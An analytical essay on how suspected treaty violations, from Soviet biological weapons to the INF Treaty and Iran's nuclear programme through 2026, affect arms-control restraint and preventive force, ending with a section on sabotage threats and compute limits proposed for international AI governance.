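American intelligence may have encouraged the mistaken Soviet belief that the United States had a secret biological weapons programme. In the 1960s Joseph Cassidy, an American army sergeant who pretended to spy for Moscow while working for the FBI, handed over misleading papers about nerve gas. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat and historian of the Cold War, wrote in 2000 that the United States had also used double agents to pass on false reports of a secret biological programme. The evidence for this is thinner than for the nerve-gas operation,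 which is well documented. Historians do not know how Soviet analysts interpreted the material, or whether it reached the people who decided to expand the Soviet programme.

If it did, the United States would have damaged a treaty it was obeying by convincing the other side that it was cheating. Such deceptions are usually meant to make a rival waste money on fruitless research. But biological weapons could be built, and the money spent pursuing them produced real ones.

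Other explanations for the Soviet expansion are at least as good. The programme already had its own laboratories and patrons. In the early 1970s, when Soviet biology had fallen badly behind and needed money, the biologist Yuri Ovchinnikov persuaded Soviet leaders that new genetic techniques would make better weapons. Moscow also resisted inspections, which a government that feared an American programme had reason to want. Soviet propaganda about American germ warfare does not show what leaders believed, because officials who invent one charge may sincerely believe another. On this evidence, suspicion helped Soviet officials defend a programme they would probably have expanded anyway.

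The roles were reversed in 1992, when Yeltsin admitted the Soviet violation. American officials then had much better evidence of cheating than Moscow had ever had, but the United States still did not resume making biological weapons. Nixon had given them up before there was a treaty, without asking for anything in return. His speechwriter William Safire remembered him explaining, "If somebody uses germs on us, we'll nuke 'em." Biological weapons are also much cheaper than nuclear ones, so their spread to many states would have been worse for the United States than for its weaker enemies.

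The United States responded by working on vaccines and paying former Soviet weapons scientists to do civilian research. But in the late 1990s the CIA also built a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet, filled it with harmless material, and tested how well it worked. Some American officials thought the convention forbade this, and if Russian intelligence had found out, it could have reported the project as proof that the United States was cheating.

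### One accused country, two treaties

In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of breaking two treaties at the same time. The administration abandoned the limits of one but stayed in the other, so comparing the two cases is especially useful for judging whether suspected cheating makes states abandon limits.

SALT II, signed in 1979, capped American and Soviet long-range missiles and bombers. The Senate never approved it, but both governments said they would respect its limits. From 1984 the United States accused the Soviet Union of encrypting data from missile tests to hide it, and of testing two new types of land-based missile when the treaty allowed one. Moscow said that one of the two, the SS-25, was a permitted update of an older missile. The encryption charge was well founded, but the SS-25 charge depended on the size of a Soviet missile from the 1960s about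 which American information was poor.

In May 1986 Reagan announced that the United States would no longer base its decisions on the limits in the SALT II treaty. On 28 November the US Air Force put into service its 131st B-52 bomber equipped with long-range cruise missiles, which took the country one over the combined limit of 1,320 multiple-warhead missiles and cruise-missile bombers. The Soviet Union said it would keep to the limits for the time being.

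Suspected cheating is a poor explanation for Reagan's decision to abandon the SALT II limits in 1986. He had campaigned against the treaty in 1980, before most of the charges existed, and it would have expired at the end of 1985 even if the Senate had approved it. The Soviet Union was scrapping older missiles and submarines to stay within the main numerical limits. The alleged violations also did not require more B-52s with cruise missiles, which the air force had been planning since the 1970s. The administration does not seem to have considered its suspicions urgent, since it respected the limits for two years after first publishing its charges and in 1985 even dismantled a missile submarine to make room for a new one.

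The 1972 ABM Treaty, which limited missile defences, survived a clearer violation. American satellites spotted a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk in 1983, and by 1985 the US government was calling it a violation outright. Three American congressmen visited in 1987 and found an unfinished building. The Soviet government admitted the breach in 1989.

Reagan had a motive to use the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk as an excuse to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, because the treaty restricted the missile defence plan he had announced in March 1983. But he stayed in it. The United States had no new defences ready to deploy, and Congress would not pay for tests that broke the traditional reading of the treaty. The treaty also limited Soviet defences, and the Soviet Union already had a working system around Moscow that it could have expanded sooner than the United States could have built one. In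 October 1985 the administration announced a looser reading of the treaty that would have allowed more testing in space, although it said it would keep to the stricter one for the moment. Restraint therefore weakened somewhat in the period of the violation, but most of this had more to do with Reagan's plans than with the radar.

The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, once the Pentagon had interceptors that it wanted to install in Alaska. By then, the treaty had lasted more than a decade after a proven violation.

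### North Korea's second route

Under the Agreed Framework of 1994, North Korea froze its plutonium programme in return for 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year and, eventually, two nuclear power reactors. The limits applied to North Korea, so the United States could withdraw only its aid.

In the summer of 2002, American intelligence agencies concluded from North Korea's purchases that it was working on a large uranium enrichment plant. James Kelly, an assistant secretary of state, confronted officials in Pyongyang about it that October. The American delegation thought the North Koreans had admitted to it, but North Korea later denied having done so. Shipments of fuel oil to North Korea stopped in December. Within weeks North Korea expelled the inspectors and began restarting its frozen reactor, and in January 2003 it announced it was leaving the NPT.

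American officials were right to suspect that North Korea was working on uranium enrichment, but it is less certain that they were right about the scale. Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, wrote in 2006 that A. Q. Khan's network had supplied nearly two dozen centrifuges, enough to learn from but far too few to make bomb material at a useful rate. In 2002 the CIA thought a plant might be running by about the middle of the decade, but in 2007 a senior intelligence official told the Senate that the agencies had only moderate confidence that a production-scale programme existed. The first plant that outsiders saw, in 2010, had about 2,000 centrifuges, and nobody outside North Korea knows when work on it began.

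Some American officials had wanted to end the Agreed Framework well before this. John Bolton, then an under secretary of state, later wrote in his memoirs that the intelligence was "the hammer I had been looking for" to shatter it. The United States was also behind on its own commitments. The original target for finishing the first power reactor was 2003, but builders did not pour the first concrete until August 2002.

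In 1998 the Clinton administration also suspected a serious breach by North Korea, at tunnels in Kumchang-ri, but it kept the oil flowing while it spent months negotiating a visit. The evidence was better in 2002, which may partly explain the different response. But the Clinton administration had negotiated the framework and wanted to save it, whereas many in the Bush administration thought it rewarded blackmail. By cutting off the oil, the Bush administration also gave up the freeze on plutonium. North Korea's stored spent fuel already contained enough plutonium for about half a dozen bombs, while the enrichment plant was probably years from producing anything. If the administration had been concerned only about a North Korean bomb, it should have put the plutonium first.

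### The missile that ended the INF Treaty

The dispute over the INF Treaty is the best case for the view that suspicion ends restraint, because the treaty was in force, the violation was real, and the United States gave it as the reason for leaving. The violation involved the 9M729, a Russian cruise missile launched from a truck. American officials raised the issue privately in 2013 and announced in July 2014 that Russia had tested a missile the treaty banned. US intelligence later said that Russia had disguised the tests by dividing them into two kinds, each of which would look lawful on its own.

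For several years Russia said it did not know which missile Washington meant. After American officials named it as the 9M729 in late 2017, Russia acknowledged the missile but said its range was 480 km, just under the 500 km limit. NATO's members backed the American finding in December 2018. The next month Russian officers showed diplomats and journalists a launch tube, but the tube could not show how far the missile flew. In October 2025 Ukraine said that Russia had been firing 9M729s at its territory and that one had flown more than 1,200 km. Ukraine is at war with Russia and is not impartial, but its claim is consistent with what Washington had said for a decade.

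The United States stayed in the treaty for five years after making its charge public. The Obama administration tried to persuade Russia to comply again, and the Trump administration at first did the same while funding research on a missile of its own. The United States suspended its obligations in February 2019 and left the treaty on 2 August. Sixteen days later it tested a ground-launched cruise missile, which flew more than 500 km. It fired the missile from a Mark 41 launcher. Russia had said for years that the presence of this type of launcher at an American missile-defence base in Romania violated the treaty.

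The United States had no military need to leave the INF Treaty over Russia's 9M729 missile. General Paul Selva, the second-ranking American officer, told the Senate in 2017 that the missiles, where they were then deployed, gave Russia no real advantage in Europe. The treaty also allowed the United States to respond with missiles on ships and aircraft.

China was a stronger reason than Russia's suspected cheating for the United States to leave the INF Treaty. China had never joined, and the head of American forces in the Pacific testified in 2017 that about 95% of the missiles in its land-based force would have violated the treaty if it had. When Trump announced in October 2018 that he would withdraw, he mentioned both Russia and China. His national security adviser, John Bolton, had argued in a 2011 newspaper article that the treaty should either include countries such as China or end. American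 officials first confronted Russia about the 9M729 missile two years after that article.

Even so, Washington probably would not have left the INF Treaty in 2019 if Russia had been complying. European allies would have fought a withdrawal meant to counter China, because the treaty protected them, and many members of Congress would have joined them. Russia's violation took away their best argument for keeping the treaty.

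### Why some limits survived

| Limit and suspecting state | Was the suspicion right? | Did that state want what the limit blocked? | What the limit still gave it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test ban: United States since 2019 | Unproven | Some officials did | A lasting lead in test data | No nuclear explosion announced, but commitment weaker |
| Biological weapons: Soviet Union, 1970s | No | Yes | A rival without such weapons, though Moscow doubted this | Soviet programme grew |
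| Biological weapons: United States after 1992 | Yes | No | Fewer states with a cheap weapon | Restraint held |
| SALT II: United States, 1986 | Partly | Yes | A cap on Soviet missiles | Limits dropped |
| ABM Treaty: United States, 1983–89 | Yes | Yes, but it had nothing to deploy | A cap on Soviet defences | Treaty held |
| Agreed Framework: United States, 2002 | Yes, though the scale was unclear | Many officials wanted to stop the aid | A freeze on plutonium | Bargain ended |
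| INF Treaty: United States, 2019 | Yes | Yes, mainly for Asia | Some protection for European allies | Treaty ended |

As the third column shows, a limit usually fell when a government wanted what it blocked and could go ahead soon. Governments that did not want the weapon, or had nothing ready, put up with cheating they considered proven. Whether the suspicion was right does not predict much. Washington was right about both Krasnoyarsk and the 9M729, but it stayed in the treaty that Krasnoyarsk violated and left the one that the 9M729 violated. The availability of other responses does not explain the difference either, because the suspecting state had them in all seven cases.

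The table makes the pattern look stronger than it is. Once a government has left a treaty, evidence that it wanted to leave is easy to find, because the officials who won the argument write memoirs about it. If the ABM Treaty had collapsed in 1986, historians would have quoted Reagan's speech of March 1983 as proof that he had always meant to end it. Six of the seven rows also concern the United States, whose officials argue in public and whose archives eventually open. A closed government that reacted to suspicion by starting a secret programme would appear in the table only if somebody found the programme.

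In none of the seven cases did two governments that both preferred a limit clearly lose it through a false suspicion, which is the main danger in the threshold argument. The Soviet biological case comes closest, because the suspicion was false and the reaction was enormous, but there is little sign that Soviet leaders preferred the ban. Ford's argument for small nuclear tests fits the pattern, and if the United States does test and China turns out to have been complying, the test ban would become the first good example.

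A suspicion used as a pretext can also decide whether a state leaves a treaty. Suppose three officials settle the question by majority vote. The first wants to leave whatever the evidence, the second would leave only if the chance of cheating were above 60%, and the third would stay even if cheating were certain. If they put the chance at 50%, they vote two to one to stay, and if they put it at 70%, they vote two to one to leave. Anyone who studied the first official's motives would call the suspicion a pretext, but the treaty would have survived without it. The INF Treaty probably ended in roughly this way, with Bolton as the first official and the European allies and much of Congress as the second.

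Better verification would not have changed Bolton's mind, but it might have kept undecided officials and allies from siding with him if Russia had in fact been complying.

### What the archives could settle

Dated documents are the most useful evidence, because a motive recorded before the suspicion arose cannot have come from it. Budgets and military requests are better evidence than speeches. If American commanders were asking for ground-launched missiles in Asia before 2013, Russia's 9M729 missile did not create the demand. Memoirs are less useful, since Bolton had an interest in looking consistent, and an official who left a treaty reluctantly may later claim to have distrusted it from the start.

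Records of what would have changed a government's mind are rarer but better evidence of why it abandoned a limit. For the INF Treaty, such records would show whether US officials ever agreed, before withdrawing, on what Russia could do with the 9M729 missile to persuade them to stay. Publicly, they demanded that Russia destroy every missile and launcher. Suspected cheating was part of the reason they left if internal papers show them seriously discussing lesser steps, such as a demonstration of the missile's range, but not if the papers show them worrying that Russia might comply.

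To explain the Soviet expansion, researchers would need the decisions of the early 1970s that set up Biopreparat and the intelligence reports that went to the people who made them. Those papers should cite an American programme and aim to match its supposed size if fear drove the expansion, or discuss genetics if Ovchinnikov's promises did. Papers kept by Vitaly Kataev, a Central Committee official, show that senior leaders discussed the violation around 1990, but not why it began. Researchers would also need the files on the American deceptions. A Soviet report that repeated one of the planted claims, with a recommendation attached, would nearly prove that the deception had backfired.

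The equivalent evidence for the alleged Chinese test would be the briefing papers that Trump saw before October 2025 and the secret annex to the State Department's June 2020 report. Neither is likely to become public soon, but the talks with China could provide similar evidence earlier. If Beijing let American instruments into Lop Nur and they recorded nothing above zero yield for several years, an American administration that planned to test because it suspected China should drop those plans. One that wanted to test anyway would dismiss the results, for example by claiming that the visits had covered the wrong tunnels.

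## What has happened after a violation was found?

In January 1961 the American strategist Fred Iklé complained that debates about arms control focused on how to catch a cheater and paid little attention to what to do next. He warned in *After Detection—What?* that even excellent inspections will not deter a government "if it thinks it can discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction". *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question* (Roberts, 2001) reviews the reasons a cheater might be optimistic. The victim may doubt the evidence or fail to convince its own public. It may fear the consequences of responding, which Iklé thought would include higher military spending and the risk of a faster arms race. Or it may prefer to save the treaty and other policies that "seem more promising and important than countering an accomplished evasion". Iklé did not expect world opinion to make up for a weak response,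 because people forget violations.

In the RAND study *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, Iklé (1960) distinguished military measures that only restore the position that would have existed without the agreement from measures that go further. Restoration alone is a weak threat, because a cheater who fears nothing worse can reason, as Iklé put it, "heads you lose, tails we're even".

If a hidden weapon is worth 10 points to the cheater and restoration leaves it with nothing, the cheater gains on average unless detection is certain or the programme is expensive. If the response instead leaves the cheater 10 points worse off than before it cheated, it stops gaining on average once the chance of being both caught and punished reaches 50%. If inspectors catch 70% of cheats and governments punish 70% of those caught, that chance is 49% (0.7 × 0.7), just below the threshold.

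Weak responses also reduce the amount of doubt that other governments can tolerate. In the stag-hunt example, the threshold was 29% for a government that could catch up halfway through the period, but only 17% for one that could not. A government that has seen earlier cheating go unanswered will expect to stay behind for longer. It may therefore arm at a suspicion of 20%, which it would once have tolerated, even if its rival has not changed. The suspicion may also be better founded, because governments considering cheating have seen the same weak responses.

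Roberts points out that in a treaty with many members, a violation may threaten only the cheater's neighbours, a difficulty that Iklé, who was writing mainly about a test ban, hardly considered. Middle Eastern governments took little interest in North Korea's breach of the NPT, and East Asian governments took little interest in Iraq's. Roberts also suspects that some governments dispute American evidence because arguing about it is easier than imposing a penalty.

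### From private protest to force

| Response | Example | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Private protest | Britain and the United States over Soviet biological weapons, 1990 | Visits to four sites, but the programme outlasted the Soviet Union |
| Publicity | United States over the Krasnoyarsk radar, 1980s | Moscow admitted the breach in 1989 and agreed to remove the radar |
| Sanctions | UN Security Council against Iran, 2006–15 | Iran expanded enrichment, then accepted limits in 2015 |
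| Matching the violation | United States withholding New START data, from 2023 | Russia did not resume inspections |
| Withdrawal | United States from the INF Treaty, 2019 | Neither side had a limit any longer |
| Force | Israel against Syria's reactor, 2007 | Syria lost the reactor but stopped cooperating with inspectors |

Milder responses worked best when the accuser controlled something else the violator wanted. Publicity over Krasnoyarsk worked partly because Moscow wanted arms agreements that Washington had made conditional on resolving the issue. Withholding New START data gave Washington much less leverage because Russia had already decided it could do without the exchange. Withdrawal penalises a violator that valued the treaty, but it also frees the violator from the treaty's limits.

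Sanctions are hard to judge because governments usually combine them with offers and threats. Robert Gallucci, who negotiated the 1994 agreement with North Korea, said they played an important part in persuading its leaders, according to Roberts. Senator Malcolm Wallop thought that legal quibbling over Soviet violations in the 1980s distracted Americans from the state of their own armed forces, and he wanted the United States to respond by strengthening them. This is close to Iklé's view that the victim of a violation has to be willing to spend money.

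### Libya's bargain

Libya came closest to fully restoring the limits it had broken. After it renounced its programme in December 2003, American and British teams flew out centrifuge parts and weapon design documents within weeks. Libya accepted the Additional Protocol and joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. The United States lifted most of its sanctions in 2004 and removed Libya from its list of state sponsors of terrorism in 2006.

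Muammar Gaddafi, Libya's ruler, probably gave up his nuclear programme in response to several pressures. Supporters of the Iraq war said he had feared that Libya would be invaded next, and the timing fits, since the secret talks began in March 2003. But Libya had already offered to discuss its chemical weapons in 1999, when it was trying to end its isolation over the bombing of an airliner at Lockerbie. The seizure of centrifuge parts in October 2003 then showed Gaddafi that Western governments knew about his suppliers. The programme had also produced little for its cost, and much of the equipment was still in boxes.

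Two problems with the bargain emerged in 2011. Libya's new authorities found artillery shells filled with mustard gas that Gaddafi had never declared, so he had kept some weapons hidden even while cooperating. The more serious problem was that the reward for disarming came to look unreliable. NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow Gaddafi that year, and the rebels killed him. North Korea's foreign ministry said Libya's disarmament had been a trick to make the country easier to invade. NATO intervened because of Gaddafi's attacks on an uprising, not because of his old weapons programmes, but another ruler considering the same offer would mainly notice that Gaddafi had been overthrown and killed after disarming.

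### The bombing of Al Kibar

In 2007 Israel showed the Americans its photographs of Syria's reactor, and Prime Minister Ehud Olmert asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. American intelligence agencies were highly confident that the building was a reactor, but had low confidence that it was part of a weapons programme because they had found no plant for extracting plutonium from its fuel. After the mistakes over Iraq, Bush would not attack on that basis. He proposed exposing the reactor and demanding that Syria dismantle it under inspection.

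Olmert thought this would give Syria time to start the reactor, and that bombing it once it was running could spread radioactive material. Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor on the night of 5–6 September. Israel said nothing officially until 2018, which allowed President Bashar al-Assad to pretend that nothing important had happened, and Syria did not retaliate.

The strike succeeded in stopping a bomb, and nobody has found evidence that Syria built another reactor. It did much less to restore the agreement. Syria let inspectors visit the ruins once, then refused to let them return or see three other places that they thought had served the project. The IAEA's Board reported Syria to the Security Council in 2011, and the Council did nothing. Inspectors could not take samples at those places until 2024, and the following year the agency reported uranium particles at one of them. Bush's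 plan might have produced answers much earlier, but it might also have left Assad with a working reactor.

### Iran from the 2015 deal to the latest war

UN sanctions did not stop Iran's enrichment programme, which grew from a few hundred centrifuges in 2006 to about 19,000, but they helped bring Iran into negotiations. Under the deal it reached with six powers in July 2015, Iran put about two-thirds of its centrifuges into storage, gave up nearly all its enriched uranium and accepted closer inspection. American officials estimated that Iran would then need about a year to produce enough material for one bomb, compared with two or three months before.

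The deal also addressed one of Iklé's problems. If Iran broke the terms, any of the other parties could bring back UN sanctions without a new vote that Russia or China might veto. The negotiators had planned less carefully for an American breach. The United States left in May 2018, while inspectors were still confirming that Iran was complying, and restored its own sanctions. Iran began to exceed the limits a year later and by April 2021 was enriching uranium to 60%, compared with about 90% for weapons-grade uranium.

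On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance (*IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*, The Jerusalem Post). Israel attacked Iran the next day, and American bombers struck Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on 22 June. Iran then suspended cooperation with the inspectors. Britain, France and Germany used the snapback procedure to restore UN sanctions that September, but this did not get the inspectors back into the bombed sites.

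A second war began on 28 February 2026, and attackers hit nuclear facilities again, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). In June Washington and Tehran signed an interim memorandum. *IAEA Chief Says Inspections Of Iran Nuclear Sites Will Resume* (Pandey, 2026) reports that Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, expected the memorandum to open the enrichment sites to inspectors. Inspectors had not gained access to those sites by the autumn.

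The IAEA Board voted 23 to three on 9 September to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia and China, which can veto any new measure there, both voted against, so Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) considers action by the Council unlikely. In 2006 the Council responded to a similar report with binding demands and then sanctions. Action is less likely now because the great powers' relations with one another and with Iran have changed. The evidence of non-compliance is, if anything, clearer than it was in 2006.

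### What the inspectors can no longer account for

Before the June 2025 attacks, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%. Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections* reports that this would be enough for ten weapons by the agency's yardstick if Iran enriched it further, and that the agency and Western governments believe most of it survived. The yardstick, called a significant quantity, is 25 kg of uranium-235. At 60%, the stockpile would contain about 265 kg, more than ten times that amount.

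Inspectors have not been able to confirm any of this since. By November 2025 they had returned to some of the 13 facilities undamaged in the attacks but to none of the seven damaged ones, according to Israel National News. In February 2026 the agency said it could give no information about the stockpile's "current size, composition or whereabouts" (PBS). In March Grossi said a significant amount of it was probably in tunnels at Isfahan. The agency's overall assessment had hardly changed by June, after three months of war, according to Shafaq News' *IAEA lost track of Iran's enriched uranium after US-Israeli strikes*.

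Isfahan may also have an enrichment plant that no inspector has seen. Iran told the agency about it on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, when the bombing began. In a November 2026 report quoted in Fakti.bg's *IAEA warns about Iran*, the agency admits that it does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. According to the same report, described in Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*, inspectors visited the Bushehr power reactor in September but have had no access to other facilities. The agency therefore cannot rule out that Iran has diverted declared material.

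This does not show that Iran has diverted anything, but the uncertainty may outlast the ban on visits. If inspectors returned and found 90% of the stockpile, the missing 44 kg would contain about 26 kg of uranium-235, slightly more than a significant quantity. Weighing the rest would not show how much of the missing material was under rubble and how much, if any, had been hidden.

Iran says it cannot admit inspectors while it faces the threat of attack. ABNA24's *War of Statements at IAEA Meeting*, a strongly pro-Tehran account, says Iran fears that Washington would use the inspectors' information to choose targets. Western governments reply that Grossi sees no technical obstacle to visits. Iran's fear is reasonable, since its enemies have bombed inspected facilities in two wars. But it is a weaker excuse for refusing to supply an updated account of the nuclear material, because an attacker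 would learn less from a figure for how much survived than from a visit.

The dispute remains unresolved. Iran's president said in September that his country would accept verification as part of a wider agreement. On 20 November President Trump complained that Iran did not want a deal acceptable to him. JNS's *Trump wants 'real deal' with Tehran that is 'acceptable to me'* (2026) relays a CBS report that the United States and Israel were considering another offensive. Later that month Trump told Fox News that he was inclined to start one early in 2027 unless the indirect talks succeeded.

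### When an unclear signal leads to war

A government that fears its rival is secretly arming may attack without waiting for proof. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) models this choice. The rival first decides whether to invest in a new military capability, which would arrive later. If it invests, the government may or may not see a clear sign of this. The government then either attacks or makes a peaceful offer.

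Let *E* be the value of the shift in power that arming would bring, *W* the cost of a preventive war, *k* the cost of arming, and *s* the chance that arming produces a visible sign. War can break out only if

*E* > *W* and (1 − *s*)*E* > *k*.

The first condition means that stopping the shift is worth a war. The second means that the rival's gain from arming, multiplied by the chance of arming undetected, is greater than the cost of arming. If arming were always visible, the second condition would fail, and the rival would not arm because it would know that arming meant war. Debs and Monteiro therefore conclude that complete transparency brings peace.

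With *E* at 30, *W* at 20 and *k* at 6, their equations give these results.

| Chance that arming is visible | Chance of war | Share of wars fought against a rival that was not arming |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 79% | 27% |
| 50% | 76% | 16% |
| 70% | 74% | 6% |
| 80% or more | 0% | None |

Better monitoring barely reduces the chance of war until it is good enough to deter arming altogether, but it protects innocent states well before that. The high chances of war come from the numbers in the example, and the sudden drop once arming is deterred depends on both governments calculating exactly. Real governments also have options the model leaves out, such as imposing sanctions or asking for an inspection.

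The model fits Israel's attack of June 2025 fairly well, since both of its conditions for war were probably present. An Iranian bomb would have been a large shift in power. Israel could also expect a war to do it less harm, because the year before it had badly weakened Iran's ally Hezbollah and damaged Iranian air defences. Going further would have taken Iran fairly little extra effort, because it had already built the enrichment plants. It was also unclear whether Iran was arming. The enrichment was open, but designing a weapon takes only small, easily hidden sites, and the inspectors had lost much of their access in 2021. In March 2025 the US director of national intelligence told Congress that Iran was not building a bomb, while Israel said it had evidence of secret work. The model cannot establish whether Iran had decided to arm, and it allows for a war even if Iran had not.

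### Whether force drives programmes underground

In the basic model, a preventive war is a permanent solution. Debs and Monteiro's longer version allows the defeated rival to try again after a delay. If a payoff next year is worth 0.9 times the same payoff now, a war that delays the rival by ten years makes sense when the yearly value of the shift exceeds about 15% of the war's cost. For a delay of only one year, the threshold is 53%. After the June 2025 strikes, the Pentagon estimated a delay of up to two years, while a leaked early American intelligence assessment estimated a few months. The second war began eight months after the strikes.

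Critics of force argue that it teaches the target to hide its programme, so the next attack delays it less. They usually cite Iraq, whose large secret enrichment effort followed Israel's attack on Osirak. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a Norwegian political scientist who interviewed Iraqi scientists, found that the attack turned an unfocused programme into a determined one. In The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026), Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, gives the same explanation for his country's underground sites, though he has an obvious interest in blaming the attackers.

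Syria is the best evidence that force can work. It depended heavily on North Korean help, had no second route to a bomb and fell into civil war four years after the strike. Iran had thousands of experienced staff and a stockpile that bombs may have buried rather than destroyed. Force therefore seems most useful against a project that depends on one facility, and least useful against one whose important parts can be moved. The strikes reduced inspectors' access in both countries, but Iran had already restricted it before the bombing, so the strikes don't account for all of the lost knowledge.

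### Sabotage as a threat against AI projects

Some proposals for AI would make this kind of attack a standing threat. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that a state close to dominating its rivals through AI should expect them to sabotage its project. The rivals might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs, then attack power supplies or bomb data centres. Fear of this would discourage every state from seeking such dominance. The paper calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and says the great powers are already in this position. To keep it stable, the paper recommends that governments agree on the steps of escalation and build data centres away from cities.

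*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at MIRI, proposes putting the threat inside a treaty. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations and monitor those above 10²². It would respond to a violation first with sanctions and visa bans. If those failed, it would disrupt the project, if necessary by destroying the equipment. An agreed number is a clearer line than a "bid for dominance", and a state would know in advance what it risked by crossing it. Scher and colleagues accept that governments do not yet have the political will for any of this.

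Several critics doubt that threats of sabotage would work. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues that rivals cannot observe AI progress well enough, so they might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. The forecaster Peter Wildeford makes a similar objection and adds that sabotage might not stop a project for long. RAND's Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr question whether such attacks would be reliable and warn that they could escalate. The comparison with nuclear deterrence is also loose, because nuclear retaliation follows an obvious attack, while a government would have to sabotage a project before the danger arrives, using whatever intelligence it has.

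Defenders can reply that deterrence does not need certainty, because a government planning to spend billions on a data centre must consider even a moderate chance of losing it. Sabotage also need not lead to war. The Stuxnet computer worm, which the United States and Israel are widely believed to have made, wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2009. Iran did not go to war over it, though it replaced the machines within months.

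When a government can sabotage a project at little loss to itself, its threat is easier to believe. But in Debs and Monteiro's model this also lowers *W*, so the government will act to prevent smaller shifts in power and may act on suspicion more often. The model also shows why small hidden projects are so hard to deter. The threat works only if the chance of detection, *s*, is at least 1 − *k*/*E*. With *E* at 30, deterring a project costing 6 points requires an 80% chance of detection, but deterring one costing a single point requires 97%.

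The proposed ban on large training runs has the same weakness. An H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second in practice, so 10,000 hidden chips, the low estimate of what a state could hide, would pass the limit of 10²⁴ calculations in about three days. No coalition could detect that run, agree on the evidence and respond before it ended. A threat to bomb a nuclear power over one such run would not be believable either, since Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model already released, took about four times that many calculations. The threat is more credible against a hidden project with hundreds of thousands of chips, because the stakes are higher and the building is easier to find.

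Even there, the threat of force could undermine the agreement that is supposed to make the use of force rare. MIRI's plan requires states to reveal where their chips are and also reserves the right to destroy chips. A government that trusted the coalition would see this register as protection against false accusations, but one that remembered the bombing of Natanz might see it as a list of targets and leave some of its chips off.
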